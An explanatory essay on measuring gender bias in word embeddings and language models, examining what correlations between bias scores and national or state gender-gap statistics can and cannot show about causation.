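# What correlations between language-model bias and gender gaps can and cannot show

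## Word embeddings, bias scores and gender-gap statistics

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. A computer program learns the numbers from the words that appear nearby in a large body of text, called the corpus. Words with similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. Because people write "nurse" near "she" more often than they write "engineer" near "she", embeddings contain associations between words and genders. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have turned those associations into bias scores, and some have compared the scores with gender gaps, which are measured differences between women and men in outcomes such as pay, seats in parliament or degrees. Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for 99 countries and 51 US regions in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*. They found that several scores correlated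 with the gaps, but warned that their analyses "do not describe causality". What such a correlation can show depends on how researchers produce the bias scores and gap statistics and how they compare them.

### Learning vectors from neighbouring words

Word embeddings build on an observation linguists made in the 1950s, that words with similar meanings tend to occur near the same words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of "oculist" and "eye-doctor", which both tend to occur near "eye" and "examined". The simplest embedding of a word counts how often other words appear within a few words of it. In the book's table of counts from Wikipedia, "pie" appears near "cherry" 442 times and "computer" twice. For "strawberry" the counts are 60 and 0, and for "digital" they are 5 and 1,670. Each row of counts is a vector. The vectors for the two fruits point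 in roughly the same direction, and the vector for "digital" points in a different one.

Count vectors have one entry for each word in the vocabulary, and nearly all the entries are zero. Word2vec, the most widely used embedding program, produces much shorter vectors, often of 200 or 300 numbers. It starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them as it works through the corpus. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) describes the resulting vectors as "good at predicting the nearby words". According to *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2018), each context that "nurse" shares with "she" or "woman" moves its vector slightly toward the feminine end of the space, and each context that "engineer" shares with "his" or "man" moves its vector slightly toward the masculine end. Two words can end up close together without ever appearing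 in the same sentence, as "doctor" and "lawyer" will if both keep appearing near "job".

Word embeddings have an advantage over counting how often two words appear together. Writers tend not to mention what readers already expect, so "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", as Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) note in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* Counting these pairs would therefore associate "nurse" with men. In the embedding they studied, trained on Google News articles, "nurse" is nonetheless closer to the female words.

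The vectors depend only on the corpus and the program's settings, so a researcher can compare places or periods by splitting the text and training a separate embedding on each part. Friedman and colleagues trained one embedding for each country and each state, and Kozlowski and colleagues did the same for successive periods of the twentieth century. The raw numbers in separately trained embeddings can't be compared directly. For example, the first number in the vector for "nurse" in a Kenyan embedding has nothing to do with the first number in a Canadian one. Bias scores avoid this problem because they compare words only with other words in the same embedding.

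Word embeddings are harder to train for small places, because they produce little text and that makes the vectors noisy. To compare US metropolitan areas, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues first trained a baseline model on an equal number of tweets from every area (*Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, 2022). They then continued the training separately for each area with 500,000 of its own tweets, so that every local model started from the same common usage and moved toward local usage. They repeated the whole process five times and averaged the scores.

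### Axis projection

A bias score is any number, worked out from an embedding, that measures how much closer a set of words lies to one gender than to the other. Friedman and colleagues mainly used axis projection. They averaged the vectors of female pronouns and nouns into a single vector, *female*, did the same for *male*, and took the line that runs from male to female. The score of a word set W is how far its members point along that line, on average:

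score(W) = average over w in W of: w · (female − male) / ||female − male||

The dot means to multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The double bars mean a vector's length, and dividing a vector by its length leaves only its direction.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers per word, with female = (1, 3) and male = (3, 1). Then female − male = (−2, 2). Dividing this by its length, √8 (about 2.83), gives the direction (−0.71, 0.71). If "minister" is (2, 1), its score is 2 × (−0.71) + 1 × 0.71 = −0.71, on the male side. If "nurse" is (1, 2), its score is 1 × (−0.71) + 2 × 0.71 = +0.71, on the female side.

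A set containing both words scores zero. A set can therefore look neutral either because all its words score near zero or because strong scores in opposite directions cancel out. The score also depends on the length of each word's vector. If the vector for "minister" were (4, 2), it would point in the same direction as before, but the word's score would double. Bolukbasi et al. and Kozlowski et al. avoid this by first scaling every vector to length 1. When Bolukbasi et al. projected occupations onto the line between "he" and "she", the occupations at the female extreme included "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those at the male extreme included "maestro", "skipper" and "captain".

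### The Word Embedding Association Test

The other score that recurs in this literature was modeled on a psychological test, the Implicit Association Test (IAT). The IAT times people as they sort words into paired categories, such as one key for flowers and pleasant words and another for insects and unpleasant words, and then times them again with the pairing switched. If a person is faster with one pairing, psychologists interpret this as a sign that the person links those concepts more readily.

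Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, kept the psychologists' word lists and replaced reaction time with the similarity of vectors. They called the result the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y (say, male names and female names), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (say, career words and family words). For a single target word w, the association is

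s(w, A, B) = average over a in A of cos(w, a) − average over b in B of cos(w, b)

and the test statistic compares the two target sets:

s(X, Y, A, B) = sum over x in X of s(x, A, B) − sum over y in Y of s(y, A, B)

Researchers usually report an effect size instead, which can be at most 2. To calculate it, they subtract the average association in Y from the average in X and divide the difference by the standard deviation of the associations across all the target words.

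Because of that division, the effect size measures how cleanly two sets of words separate rather than how far apart they are. With the earlier toy vectors, if A contains only *female* and B only *male*, the cosine of "nurse" is 0.99 with *female* and 0.71 with *male*, so its association is 0.28. The association of "minister" is −0.28. The difference is 0.57 and the effect size is 2, the maximum. With one word on each side, the effect size would be 2 however small the difference was.

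WEAT effect sizes also cannot be compared directly with IAT effect sizes from people, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues themselves point out. For male and female names with career and family words, they found a WEAT effect size of 1.81 in an embedding learned from web text, while an earlier IAT with 38,797 participants had given 0.72. Because the WEAT figure depends on variation between words and the IAT figure on variation between people, the difference between them does not mean that the web text is two and a half times as biased as the participants.

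### Correlation, regression and "controlling for"

Once every country has a bias score, the researcher compares the scores with a gender-gap statistic. Here are four invented countries, with a bias score for government words (a positive score means the words are closer to the female side) and women's share of seats in parliament.

| Country | Bias score | Women's share of seats | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
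| A | −0.2 | 15% | low |
| B | −0.1 | 15% | low |
| C | 0.1 | 25% | high |
| D | 0.2 | 25% | high |

The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The calculation multiplies each country's difference from the average score by its difference from the average share, adds up the products, and scales the total to lie between −1 and 1. An r of 1 means a perfect rising line, −1 a perfect falling one, and 0 no straight-line relation. Here r is 0.95. Its square, R², is 0.90, so a straight line based on the bias score accounts for 90% of the variation in seats. The slope of that line, called the regression slope, is 3 percentage points more seats for every 0.1 increase in the score. In general, a slope can be steep while r is low, if the points scatter widely around the line, or shallow while r is high.

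Some papers report the correlation coefficient r and others report its square, R². The difference between the two is easy to underestimate. An R² of 0.30, for example, corresponds to an r of about 0.55. Friedman and colleagues report R² but add a minus sign when the correlation is negative, so −0.25 in their tables means an r of −0.5.

In the table, countries A and B have the same income, as do C and D. Within each pair, the bias score rises but the share of seats doesn't change, so a regression that includes both income and the bias score gives the score a slope of zero. Controlling for income means estimating how the score and the share of seats are related among countries with the same income. The regression can't show whether income was the right variable to control for.

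In real data, the choice of control can decide the result. Van Loon and colleagues standardized all their variables, so the regression coefficient with no controls equals r. Across 214 metropolitan areas, the coefficient between anti-Black bias on the WEAT and residents' average IAT score was 0.23. With controls for poverty, population, education, rurality and census division, it was still 0.22. Controlling only for the Black share of the population reduced it to 0.12. Controlling only for how often Black names occurred in the tweets reduced it to 0.06, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero and raises doubts about what the WEAT was measuring.

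The studies also differ in what each data point represents. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took 50 occupation words from a single embedding and found that their gender association correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of US workers in each occupation who are women. Each data point there is a word. In the country studies, each point is a whole embedding, and researchers test whether places with higher bias scores also have wider gender gaps. The correlation across words could be nearly perfect in every country even if bias scores and gender gaps were uncorrelated across countries.

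### The Global Gender Gap Index

Friedman and colleagues took their country statistics from the Global Gender Gap Index, which the World Economic Forum, the organisation behind the Davos meetings, has compiled since 2006. The World Economic Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026) lists its four parts:

- Economic Participation and Opportunity, which covers work, pay and senior posts
- Educational Attainment, which covers literacy and enrolment
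- Health and Survival, which covers the sex ratio at birth and healthy life expectancy
- Political Empowerment, which covers parliament, ministers and heads of state

According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2025* (2025), 14 indicators make up these parts. For each one, the Forum divides the women's value by the men's. If women hold 25% of the seats in a parliament and men 75%, the parity score is 0.33. A score of 1 means parity, and the gap is the difference between the score and 1. A measure that correlates positively with a "gender gap index" therefore tends to be higher where the gap is smaller.

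The index counts any female-to-male ratio above 1 as 1. Women were more likely than men to enrol in tertiary education in 109 of the 148 economies in the 2025 edition, and the index treats all 109 as equal on that indicator. It also ignores levels, so a country where few girls and equally few boys finish school scores as well as one where everybody does. The Forum accepts data up to ten years old, so a bias score from one year's tweets may be compared with a much older statistic.

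The four parts also vary across countries by very different amounts. In 2025 the world had closed 96.2% of the gap in health and 95.1% in education, with most countries close to the top, while in politics countries ranged from 0.6% in Vanuatu to 95.4% in Iceland. Where countries hardly differ, there is little variation for a bias score to correlate with, so a weak result is poor evidence that language and outcomes are unrelated. The 2026 edition covers 145 economies, and Gibson (2026), in *20 years on and gender gap parity is fracturing*, reports that 69.2% of the global gap is closed overall, 61.7% in the economy and 22.1% in politics.

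The index does not cover US states, so Friedman and colleagues assembled separate figures for them, including Census Bureau data on pay and women's share of state legislators.

### What "language-model bias" covers

Nearly all the evidence linking bias to national or state gender gaps comes from static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. "Mouse" has the same vector whether the sentence is about a rodent or a computer. Later models compute a new vector for each word in each sentence, so researchers had to find other ways to score them. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019), for example, used template sentences such as "T likes A", where T is a word like "he" or "she" and A is a career or family word, and computed bias from the model's probabilities.

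With today's large language models, "bias" mostly refers to behaviour, such as which pronoun a chatbot gives a surgeon in a story or whether it recommends a lower salary to a woman than to a man with the same record. These models still use embeddings, as Jurafsky and Martin point out. But developers train a chatbot on text from many countries at once, then train it further to change how it answers. It has no separate bias scores for Kenya and Canada, so a correlation across countries based on static embeddings cannot simply be applied to it.

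### Bias as a mirror and bias as an influence

People who talk about biased language usually mean that it reflects stereotypes or that it perpetuates them, and often they mean both. *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit* (2020) makes both claims.

The mirror view treats text as a record of the world. If most nurses are women, people will write "she" near "nurse", and the embedding will reflect that. The correlation of 0.90 for occupations fits this view well, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues call such associations "veridical", meaning true to how things are. An embedding can be useful for measuring gender gaps even if it has no effect on them.

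On the influence view, biased language helps produce the gap. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues raise the possibility that people absorb prejudice simply by learning a language, and propose this as a null hypothesis that researchers should rule out before accepting other explanations of prejudice. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe a route through software. In their hypothetical but plausible example, a search engine uses an embedding to rank the web pages of computer science students. The embedding places "John" closer to computing terms than "Mary", so the search engine ranks John's page above an otherwise identical page of Mary's, which makes Mary harder to find.

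The embeddings in the country studies could not have caused gender gaps through software, because Friedman and colleagues trained them for measurement and no employer or voter in any of the 99 countries used them. If the bias scores are connected to a cause of a pay gap, that cause must be the language the embeddings summarise, acting through what people read and hear and then how they hire or vote. Language can also both reflect gender gaps and contribute to them. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues say the relationship between people's implicit associations of gender with occupation and the gaps in who holds which job "may be mutually reinforcing", in which case a correlation would include effects in both directions.

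## The studies that report a correlation

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used a single English embedding to find the correlation of 0.90 between the gender associations of occupation words and women's share of each occupation. In 2018, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues trained embeddings on text from different decades, compared the bias in each decade's text with statistics from that decade, and found that the bias scores reflected periods of social change such as the feminism of the 1960s. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) reports a similar comparison for Japanese texts from 1900 to 1998, in which occupations with more women had stronger female stereotype scores (r = 0.36). That figure pools all the occupations and years, so it mixes differences between occupations with changes over time. In 2020, DeFranza and colleagues compared languages and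 found a relation between how strongly a language marks gender and how much gender prejudice its text contains.

None of these results shows whether places with more biased language have wider gender gaps.

### Countries and US states on Twitter

Friedman and colleagues collected public English-language tweets from 100 days in 2018 and sorted them by location. The country collections ranged from 98,000 tweets for Mauritius to 122 million for the UK. Those for the 50 US states and Washington, D.C., ranged from 450,000 for Wyoming to 65 million for California. The researchers cut every collection above 10 million tweets to 10 million before training the embeddings.

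They then grouped words into themes. The government theme included "senate", "minister" and "vote", and the communal theme included "community", "society" and "welfare". For each theme they calculated the axis projection in every country and compared it with 18 statistics from the Global Gender Gap Index. For the US regions they used five other statistics. These are some of the strongest results, along with the one for women in parliament. Minus signs on R² again mark negative correlations. A higher value of each statistic means women are doing better relative to men.

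| Places | Theme | Statistic | R² | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 countries | Communal | Economic Participation | −0.33 | −0.57 |
| 99 countries | Illness | Healthy life expectancy | −0.31 | −0.56 |
| 99 countries | Government | Overall index | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 99 countries | Government | Political Empowerment | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 99 countries | Government | Women in parliament | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 51 US regions | Threat | Women's pay relative to men's | −0.51 | −0.71 |
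| 51 US regions | Criminal | Women in state legislatures | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| 51 US regions | Persistence | Women's exercise relative to men's | 0.41 | 0.64 |

Women tend to hold more political power in countries where government words are closer to the female words. They tend to earn less for each dollar men earn in states where threat words such as "dangerous" and "scary" are closer to the female words, although the score doesn't distinguish between descriptions of women as threatening and as threatened.

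Friedman and colleagues argue that the correlations are selective, with each theme correlating with the gaps one would expect, but their tables only partly support this. Government words correlate more strongly with political empowerment than any other theme does. But they correlate more strongly with women's share of professional and technical jobs (R² of 0.20) than with women's share of seats in parliament (0.16). All nine themes in the country table correlate with professional and technical jobs, positively or negatively, at 0.12 or more. No theme exceeds 0.04 for the survey-based measure of equal wages, even though pay produced the strongest result in the United States. The two main results also can't be checked against each other, because the country table has no column for threat words and the US table has none for government words.

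A year later, *Gender Gaps Correlate with Gender Bias in Social Media Word Embeddings* (Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, 2020) extended the work to 143 countries, raised the cap to 25 million tweets, and added statistics from the United Nations and from Georgetown University's index of women's security. The R² between political words and women's share of parliament rose from 0.16 to 0.29, and the correlation between threat words and US pay equality strengthened from −0.51 to −0.57. The study also used answers from 55 of the countries to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. In countries where political words were closer to the female words, fewer people agreed that men make better political leaders than women.

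The second study isn't an independent replication. Largely the same team used the same kind of data from the same year, and the two studies share many countries and all of their US regions. The second study's main addition is the survey, which connects the bias scores to what people in those countries say they believe.

### Many tests and selected words

When researchers run many comparisons, some will look impressive by chance. The usual guard is the 5% test, which a correlation passes if data with no real relation would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. With 99 countries, an R² of about 0.04 is enough to pass.

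The country table in the 2019 paper has nine columns of themed words and 18 statistics, which makes 162 cells. (One of the "themes" is the single word "pretty", which the researchers included because it correlated more strongly with the overall index than any other single word.) If there were no real relations, about eight cells should pass the test, but 97 do, with an R² above 0.04. A stricter test, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. This raises the R² threshold to about 0.13, and 37 cells still exceed it. Luck across many tests can't produce a table like this, but the 37 cells represent far fewer than 37 separate discoveries. Many of them overlap because the index of political empowerment already contains the figures for parliament and ministers.

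Word selection is a more serious problem. For each pairing of a theme with a statistic, Friedman and colleagues used a program that sometimes dropped words from the theme to improve the fit on a fifth of the countries. They then scored the remaining words on all 99 countries, repeated the procedure five times and averaged the results.

Suppose a theme starts with 30 words. Among any 20 countries, some of those words will track women's share of parliament by chance, and a program that selects words for fit will tend to keep them. These chance correlations disappear in the other 79 countries. But the final score covers all 99, including the 20 used to choose the words, so the chance correlations still raise it. Scoring only the other 79 would have removed this advantage.

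A comparison of methods in the paper gives a rough idea of how much selection can matter. When the researchers selected words using all of the US regions instead of a fifth of them, the R² rose from 0.51 to 0.61 for threat words and pay, from 0.42 to 0.49 for criminal words and legislators, and from 0.28 to 0.30 for science and technology words and degrees. Selecting on a fifth of the regions should inflate the figures less than selecting on all of them, but the paper has no results without selection for comparison. The 2020 paper describes selecting words but doesn't mention limiting the selection to a fifth of the countries, so its higher figures could come from better embeddings, freer selection, or both.

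The choice of embedding program matters even more. In the same comparison of methods, the R² between threat words and pay, ignoring sign, was 0.61 with the researchers' preferred version of word2vec, 0.38 with FastText, 0.37 with another version of word2vec and 0.30 with GloVe. The direction was the same each time, which is reassuring. But Friedman and colleagues used the version with the highest figures for all their other experiments, so their headline numbers are closer to the top of the range than to the middle.

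A 95% interval, which comes from a method that captures the true correlation in 95% of repeated samples, gives some idea of the remaining uncertainty. The interval for r runs from 0.39 to 0.67 for government words and the overall index, and from −0.83 to −0.55 for threat words and US pay. Both are well away from zero, but they understate the uncertainty because they ignore the selection of words and programs and treat each country or state as separate evidence, even though neighbours resemble one another. The direction of the two headline correlations looks fairly secure within these data, but their exact size does not.

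### What the random words rule out

Friedman and colleagues also tested four sets of words drawn at random from the vocabulary. None had an R² above 0.09 for any country statistic, compared with 0.33 for the strongest theme. The researchers concluded that random word sets do not correlate with gender gaps.

That is a little too strong. The four random sets and 18 statistics make 72 cells, and 18 of those exceed 0.04, when chance should produce about four. For professional and technical jobs, all four random sets exceed it. Word selection may explain some of this, if the random sets went through it too. The overlap between statistics also matters, since a random set that happens to fit one statistic will tend to fit related ones. Something about the tweets, such as who writes in English in each country, may also shift many unrelated words along the gender axis at once. The US table has no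 such excess. The threshold for 51 regions is about 0.08, and at most one of the 20 random cells reaches it, about as many as chance would produce.

Putting a random set of words through this procedure doesn't produce an R² of 0.30, so the themes carry information about countries that random words mostly lack.

Random word sets can't rule out a shared cause that moves a whole theme. Suppose that people in richer countries tweet about politics in a different style, which happens to bring "senate", "minister" and "vote" closer to the female words. If women in richer countries also hold more seats, government words will correlate with seats whether or not the language has anything to do with women's political power. The change in style wouldn't push a random set such as "seven", "purple" and "walked" in a common direction, so the words' movements would mostly cancel out in the average. The random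 set would therefore score low whether the government words' correlation reflected wealth or attitudes to women.

A better control would be a coherent theme with no obvious connection to the gap. The "excellent" theme in the country table comes close. It contains words of praise such as "fantastic" and "outstanding", which have no particular connection to health, yet it correlates with women's healthy life expectancy relative to men's at an R² of 0.14, more than twice the figure for government words. It seems more likely that both vary with something else about the countries than that praising women makes them live longer.

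### Career, family and women in science

Psychologists have also compared the bias in a language with the associations of its speakers. In *Language use shapes cultural norms*, Lewis and Lupyan (2018) used results from 663,709 people in 48 countries who had taken an IAT that pairs men with careers and women with families. They measured the same association with the WEAT in embeddings of Wikipedia in 20 languages. Speakers of languages with a stronger association tended to have a stronger association themselves (r = 0.48).

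They also compared both measures with the Women, Peace, and Security Index, on which a higher score means that women are more equal and more secure. To their surprise, countries with more equality had stronger associations of men with careers on the IAT (r of 0.46), and the Netherlands was among the highest. The language scores also correlated positively with the index, but the correlation (r of 0.25) was too weak to distinguish from zero. With only 20 languages, the 95% interval runs from −0.22 to 0.62, so these data are compatible with no relation, a weak negative one, or a fairly strong positive one.

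In 2020 the two researchers extended the study to 25 languages and 657,335 people, and added a second set of embeddings that they trained on film and television subtitles. The correlation with the IAT remained, at 0.48 for Wikipedia and 0.50 for subtitles. They measured the gender gap by women's share of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). This time the correlation was in the direction most people would expect. Languages whose subtitles associated men more strongly with careers tended to be spoken in countries where women made up a smaller share of STEM graduates (r of −0.55).

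In Wikipedia, however, the same comparison gave −0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero. The two corpora may not differ at all, because their 95% intervals overlap so much. The interval is −0.81 to −0.11 for subtitles, based on 18 languages, and −0.57 to 0.25 for Wikipedia, based on 22. If they do differ, the reason may be that subtitles are closer to everyday speech. Anyone who quotes the −0.55 for subtitles should also quote the −0.19 for Wikipedia.

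The 2020 study also looked at features of language that change slowly, because grammar and vocabulary inherited from earlier generations should be less related to current attitudes if associations in text merely reflect those attitudes. Speakers of languages with more gendered job titles, such as "waiter" and "waitress", did have stronger associations on the IAT (r of 0.57). Grammatical gender, as in Spanish or German, made no reliable difference. The job-title result is limited evidence that language influences attitudes. The median age of a country's population correlated with the IAT slightly more strongly, at 0.61, and job titles don't affect age, so a correlation of this size can arise without language causing it.

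### Stronger stereotypes in richer countries

The surprising result in the 2018 study was part of a wider pattern. In *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, Napp (2023) used a version of the WEAT to measure three stereotypes: men with careers and women with family, men with mathematics and women with liberal arts, and men with science and women with arts. The embeddings came from Wikipedia and from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Both are organised by language, so Napp matched each language with the country that contributes most to its Wikipedia.

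Across 63 countries, the combined stereotype score correlated at 0.54 with income per person and at 0.67 with individualism, a measure of how much a culture puts the person before the group. Napp repeated the analysis with other word lists, other measures of wealth, and controls for continent and language family, and the pattern remained. The stereotypes were also stronger in countries that do better on the Global Gender Gap Index. That correlation was about 0.3, and most of it disappeared after Napp controlled for income or individualism.

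Napp's comparison of the United States with Bangladesh illustrates the difficulty. In the American web pages, seven of the eight career words are closer to male words than to female words, and "career" and "salary" lean male the most. In the Bengali pages, the career words lean very slightly female. Someone who used the score to measure inequality would conclude that Bangladesh had almost no career gap.

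The correlation may reflect stereotypes that people really hold. Napp suggests that where women have more formal freedom, people may attribute differences in what men and women do to their preferences, and so come to see the sexes as more different in nature. But the translated word lists may also work better in some languages than in others, or richer countries may produce more text about gender. Napp's data can't show which explanation is correct.

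The results differ for school textbooks. *Sexist textbooks* (Crawfurd, Saintis-Miller and Todd, 2024) analysed 1,255 English-language textbooks from 34 countries, about 37 million words in total. Female words were rarer than male words in 28 of the countries. Women appeared somewhat more often in richer countries' books, and countries whose books mentioned women more often also gave them stronger legal rights, even after the researchers adjusted for income. But the word counts measure only how often women appear. Stereotyped portrayals were still common in richer countries' books, so a country can improve on how often women appear without improving on how they are portrayed.

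Stronger stereotypes in rich countries can also go with larger gaps. *Gender differences in body dissatisfaction* (Napp, 2026) used surveys of over 220,000 teenagers in 41 countries and a smaller set of nine. Girls were less satisfied with their bodies than boys, and the difference was larger in more developed countries. Stereotypes that tie women to appearance more than to ability were also stronger in those countries and went with a larger gap. Some of these stereotypes were measured with embeddings.

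The direction of the relation therefore depends on both the score and the gap.

| Bias score | Gap statistic | r | Where the score is higher, women do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government words closer to female, 99 countries | Political Empowerment | 0.53 | better |
| Communal words closer to female, 99 countries | Economic Participation | −0.57 | worse |
| Men–career stereotype, subtitles in 18 languages | Women's share of STEM graduates | −0.55 | worse |
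| Men–career stereotype, Wikipedia in 22 languages | Women's share of STEM graduates | −0.19 | no reliable difference |
| Men–career stereotype, Wikipedia in 20 languages | Women, Peace, and Security Index | 0.25 | no reliable difference |
| Career, maths and science stereotypes, two corpora | Global Gender Gap Index | about 0.3 | better |

The men–career rows can be consistent even though they appear to conflict. A rich country can have many women in parliament and nearly equal schooling while few of its women take engineering degrees. Such a country would score well on an overall index and badly on STEM. The claim that more biased language goes with more inequality holds for only some pairs in the table, so any such claim should specify the score, the corpus and the gap.

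### Large language models and labour statistics

Most recent studies of large language models use the older design, in which each data point is an occupation. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) covers systems that generate pictures. Across 75 professions, the share of men in the pictures correlated with the share of men in both American and global labour statistics. The systems also exaggerated existing imbalances.

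These two findings are compatible because some kinds of error don't lower a correlation. Suppose women make up 10%, 40% and 70% of the workers in three occupations, and 30%, 60% and 90% of a model's characters in those occupations. The correlation is a perfect 1, although each of the model's figures is 20 points too high. A model that doubled every occupation's distance from 50% would also have a correlation of 1.

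Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found such a shift in OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. They asked four successive versions for stories about workers in 15 occupations, without stating the worker's gender, and compared the 9,600 stories with US labour statistics for 2025. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, the share of workers who were women was higher in the stories than in the actual workforce. The skew grew with each stage of post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. After the last stage, the odds of a female character were about three times what they were before post-training.

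The order of the occupations stayed the same, with secretaries and nurses the most likely to be women and carpenters and mechanics the least likely. So a correlation with labour statistics could stay high even as the model's output moved away from them. The first stage of post-training doesn't obviously explain the shift either. Its data contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most mentions of the chosen occupations referred to men. Researchers therefore can't assume that bias in such a model's output simply reflects its training text.

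How researchers ask the question can even reverse the direction of the skew. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks, then asked eight language models the same question. The five general-purpose models' answers correlated with the local survey at 0.81 on average.

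When the researchers instead asked the models for scripts, podcasts and other media about a person doing each task, the characters shifted toward men. The shift averaged 0.72 points on a scale from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women), and it was clearest in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. Across 12 occupations, the human answers used as a benchmark correlated with official statistics at 0.95 for American respondents but only 0.42 for Indian respondents, partly because official surveys undercount women in informal work. A model that agrees with Indian respondents may therefore disagree with Indian labour statistics.

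The correlation of 0.81 also describes agreement across roles within a country. It doesn't show that models are more biased in the languages of less equal countries. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. GPT-5-mini wrote persuasive messages to men and to women in various languages, and those to women were warmer, more emotional and less direct. The researchers added up these differences for each of 15 languages spoken mainly in one country, and compared the totals with those countries' scores on the Gender Inequality Index.

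The study found no correlation. A single company trained the model, and that training may have evened out differences between languages that separate embeddings would have preserved. The test was also weak because it covered only 15 languages. With that few, a correlation must exceed about 0.51 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a real relation as strong as the one between government words and women in parliament.

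## What a causal claim adds to a correlation

Women tend to hold more political power in countries where government words lie closer to female words, so knowing a country's bias score makes it somewhat easier to guess how much power women hold there. But the correlation, however strong, doesn't show whether more women would win seats if people in that country began to write about politics differently, which is what a campaigner or a minister usually wants to know.

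### Seeing and doing

*Methods in causal inference. Part 1* (Bulbulia, 2024) defines A as a cause of Y if changing A would change Y. In Kenya, for example, the effect of political language on women's share of seats is the difference between the share women hold now and the share they would hold if Kenyans wrote about politics in some other, specified way. The second share is hypothetical, so nobody can observe the difference.

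Researchers therefore compare averages between countries that have one kind of language and countries that have another, using each group to estimate what would have happened to the other. This works if chance decided which country got which kind of language, but otherwise the comparison can be badly misleading. Lonati, Lalive and Efferson (2024), in *Identifying culture as cause*, imagine a pill that cures only mild headaches. If only people with headaches take it, some of them will still have a headache afterwards, while everyone who skipped it will feel fine, so the pill will appear to cause headaches.

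Statisticians have a notation that keeps the two questions apart.

P(small gap | female-leaning language)

This is the share of countries with a small gender gap among those whose political language already leans female. The bar means "given".

P(small gap | do(female-leaning language))

A causal claim is about the result of an action, such as the share of countries that would have a small gender gap if someone made political language lean female in every country and let everything else respond as it normally does. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the expression for this share, written with "do", as an action, and the same expression without "do" as an observation, which is what correlations come from.

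### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram sets out what a researcher assumes about which variables influence which. An arrow from A to B means that changing A, with the other variables held fixed, could change B. A missing arrow is an assumption too, and often a bolder one, because it rules out any direct effect. Rohrer (2018), in *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation*, breaks the paths in a diagram down into three patterns:

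- Chain: language → women's candidacies → women's seats. If biased language discourages women from standing for parliament, candidacies are a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect. Language and seats will correlate, and the correlation is causal.
- Fork: language ← economic development → women's seats. Development is a confounder. Language and seats will correlate even if neither affects the other.
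- Inverted fork: rigour → publication ← originality. Publication is a collider, because both of the other variables influence it. Rigour and originality need not correlate at all.

A collider can mislead researchers who look only at cases where it has one value. Suppose that rigorous studies are no more or less original than others, and that journals publish only studies that are rigorous, original or both. A published study that isn't rigorous must then be original, so the two qualities will be negatively correlated among published studies.

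A researcher who wants to estimate the full effect of language should control for confounders but not for mediators or colliders. Controlling for a mediator removes part of the effect, and controlling for a collider can create a correlation where there is no effect. It can be hard to tell which kind a variable is, because the regression gives the same result either way. Women's education, for example, is a confounder if educated women both change how people write about politics and win more seats, but it is a mediator if biased language keeps girls out of school.

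The diagram also has to include every common cause of language and seats. Lonati and colleagues call the claim that it does "a heroic assumption that can never be tested".

### Six explanations of one correlation

At least six different diagrams could produce the correlation between government words and women's seats.

| Explanation | Diagram | How it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Language shapes outcomes | language → seats | Voters who often read about women in politics become readier to vote for them |
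| Outcomes shape language | seats → language | Once women are ministers, people write "she" near "minister" |
| A loop | language → seats → later language → later seats | Both of the above, in turn |
| A common cause | language ← development → seats | Development changes how people write and, separately, who gets elected |
| Selection | language → in the data ← seats | Only some countries and people get into the data, and language and seats both affect which |
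| An artefact of the score | score ← amount of text ← wealth → seats | Richer countries produce more text, which shifts the score although the language is the same |

Friedman and colleagues leave the direction of causation open in their 2020 study. They suggest that valuing men above women might cause gender gaps, and that the gaps might then reinforce the valuation, forming a loop. A causal diagram can't contain a loop, because no variable can be its own cause, but Rohrer shows how to represent one by giving each variable a separate entry for each point in time.

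Timing matters even without a loop. Friedman and colleagues (2019) compared tweets from 2018 with pay figures the Census Bureau published in 2016, so the tweets can't have affected that pay. If language contributed to the pay gap, it was earlier language, and the tweets are relevant only because they presumably resemble it.

Friedman and colleagues point out that English tweets miss people who lack the technology, know little English or don't use Twitter. In a country where fewer women than men have a phone or learn English, men will write more of the tweets. The gender gap would then change the bias score by changing who writes, even if no individual wrote differently.

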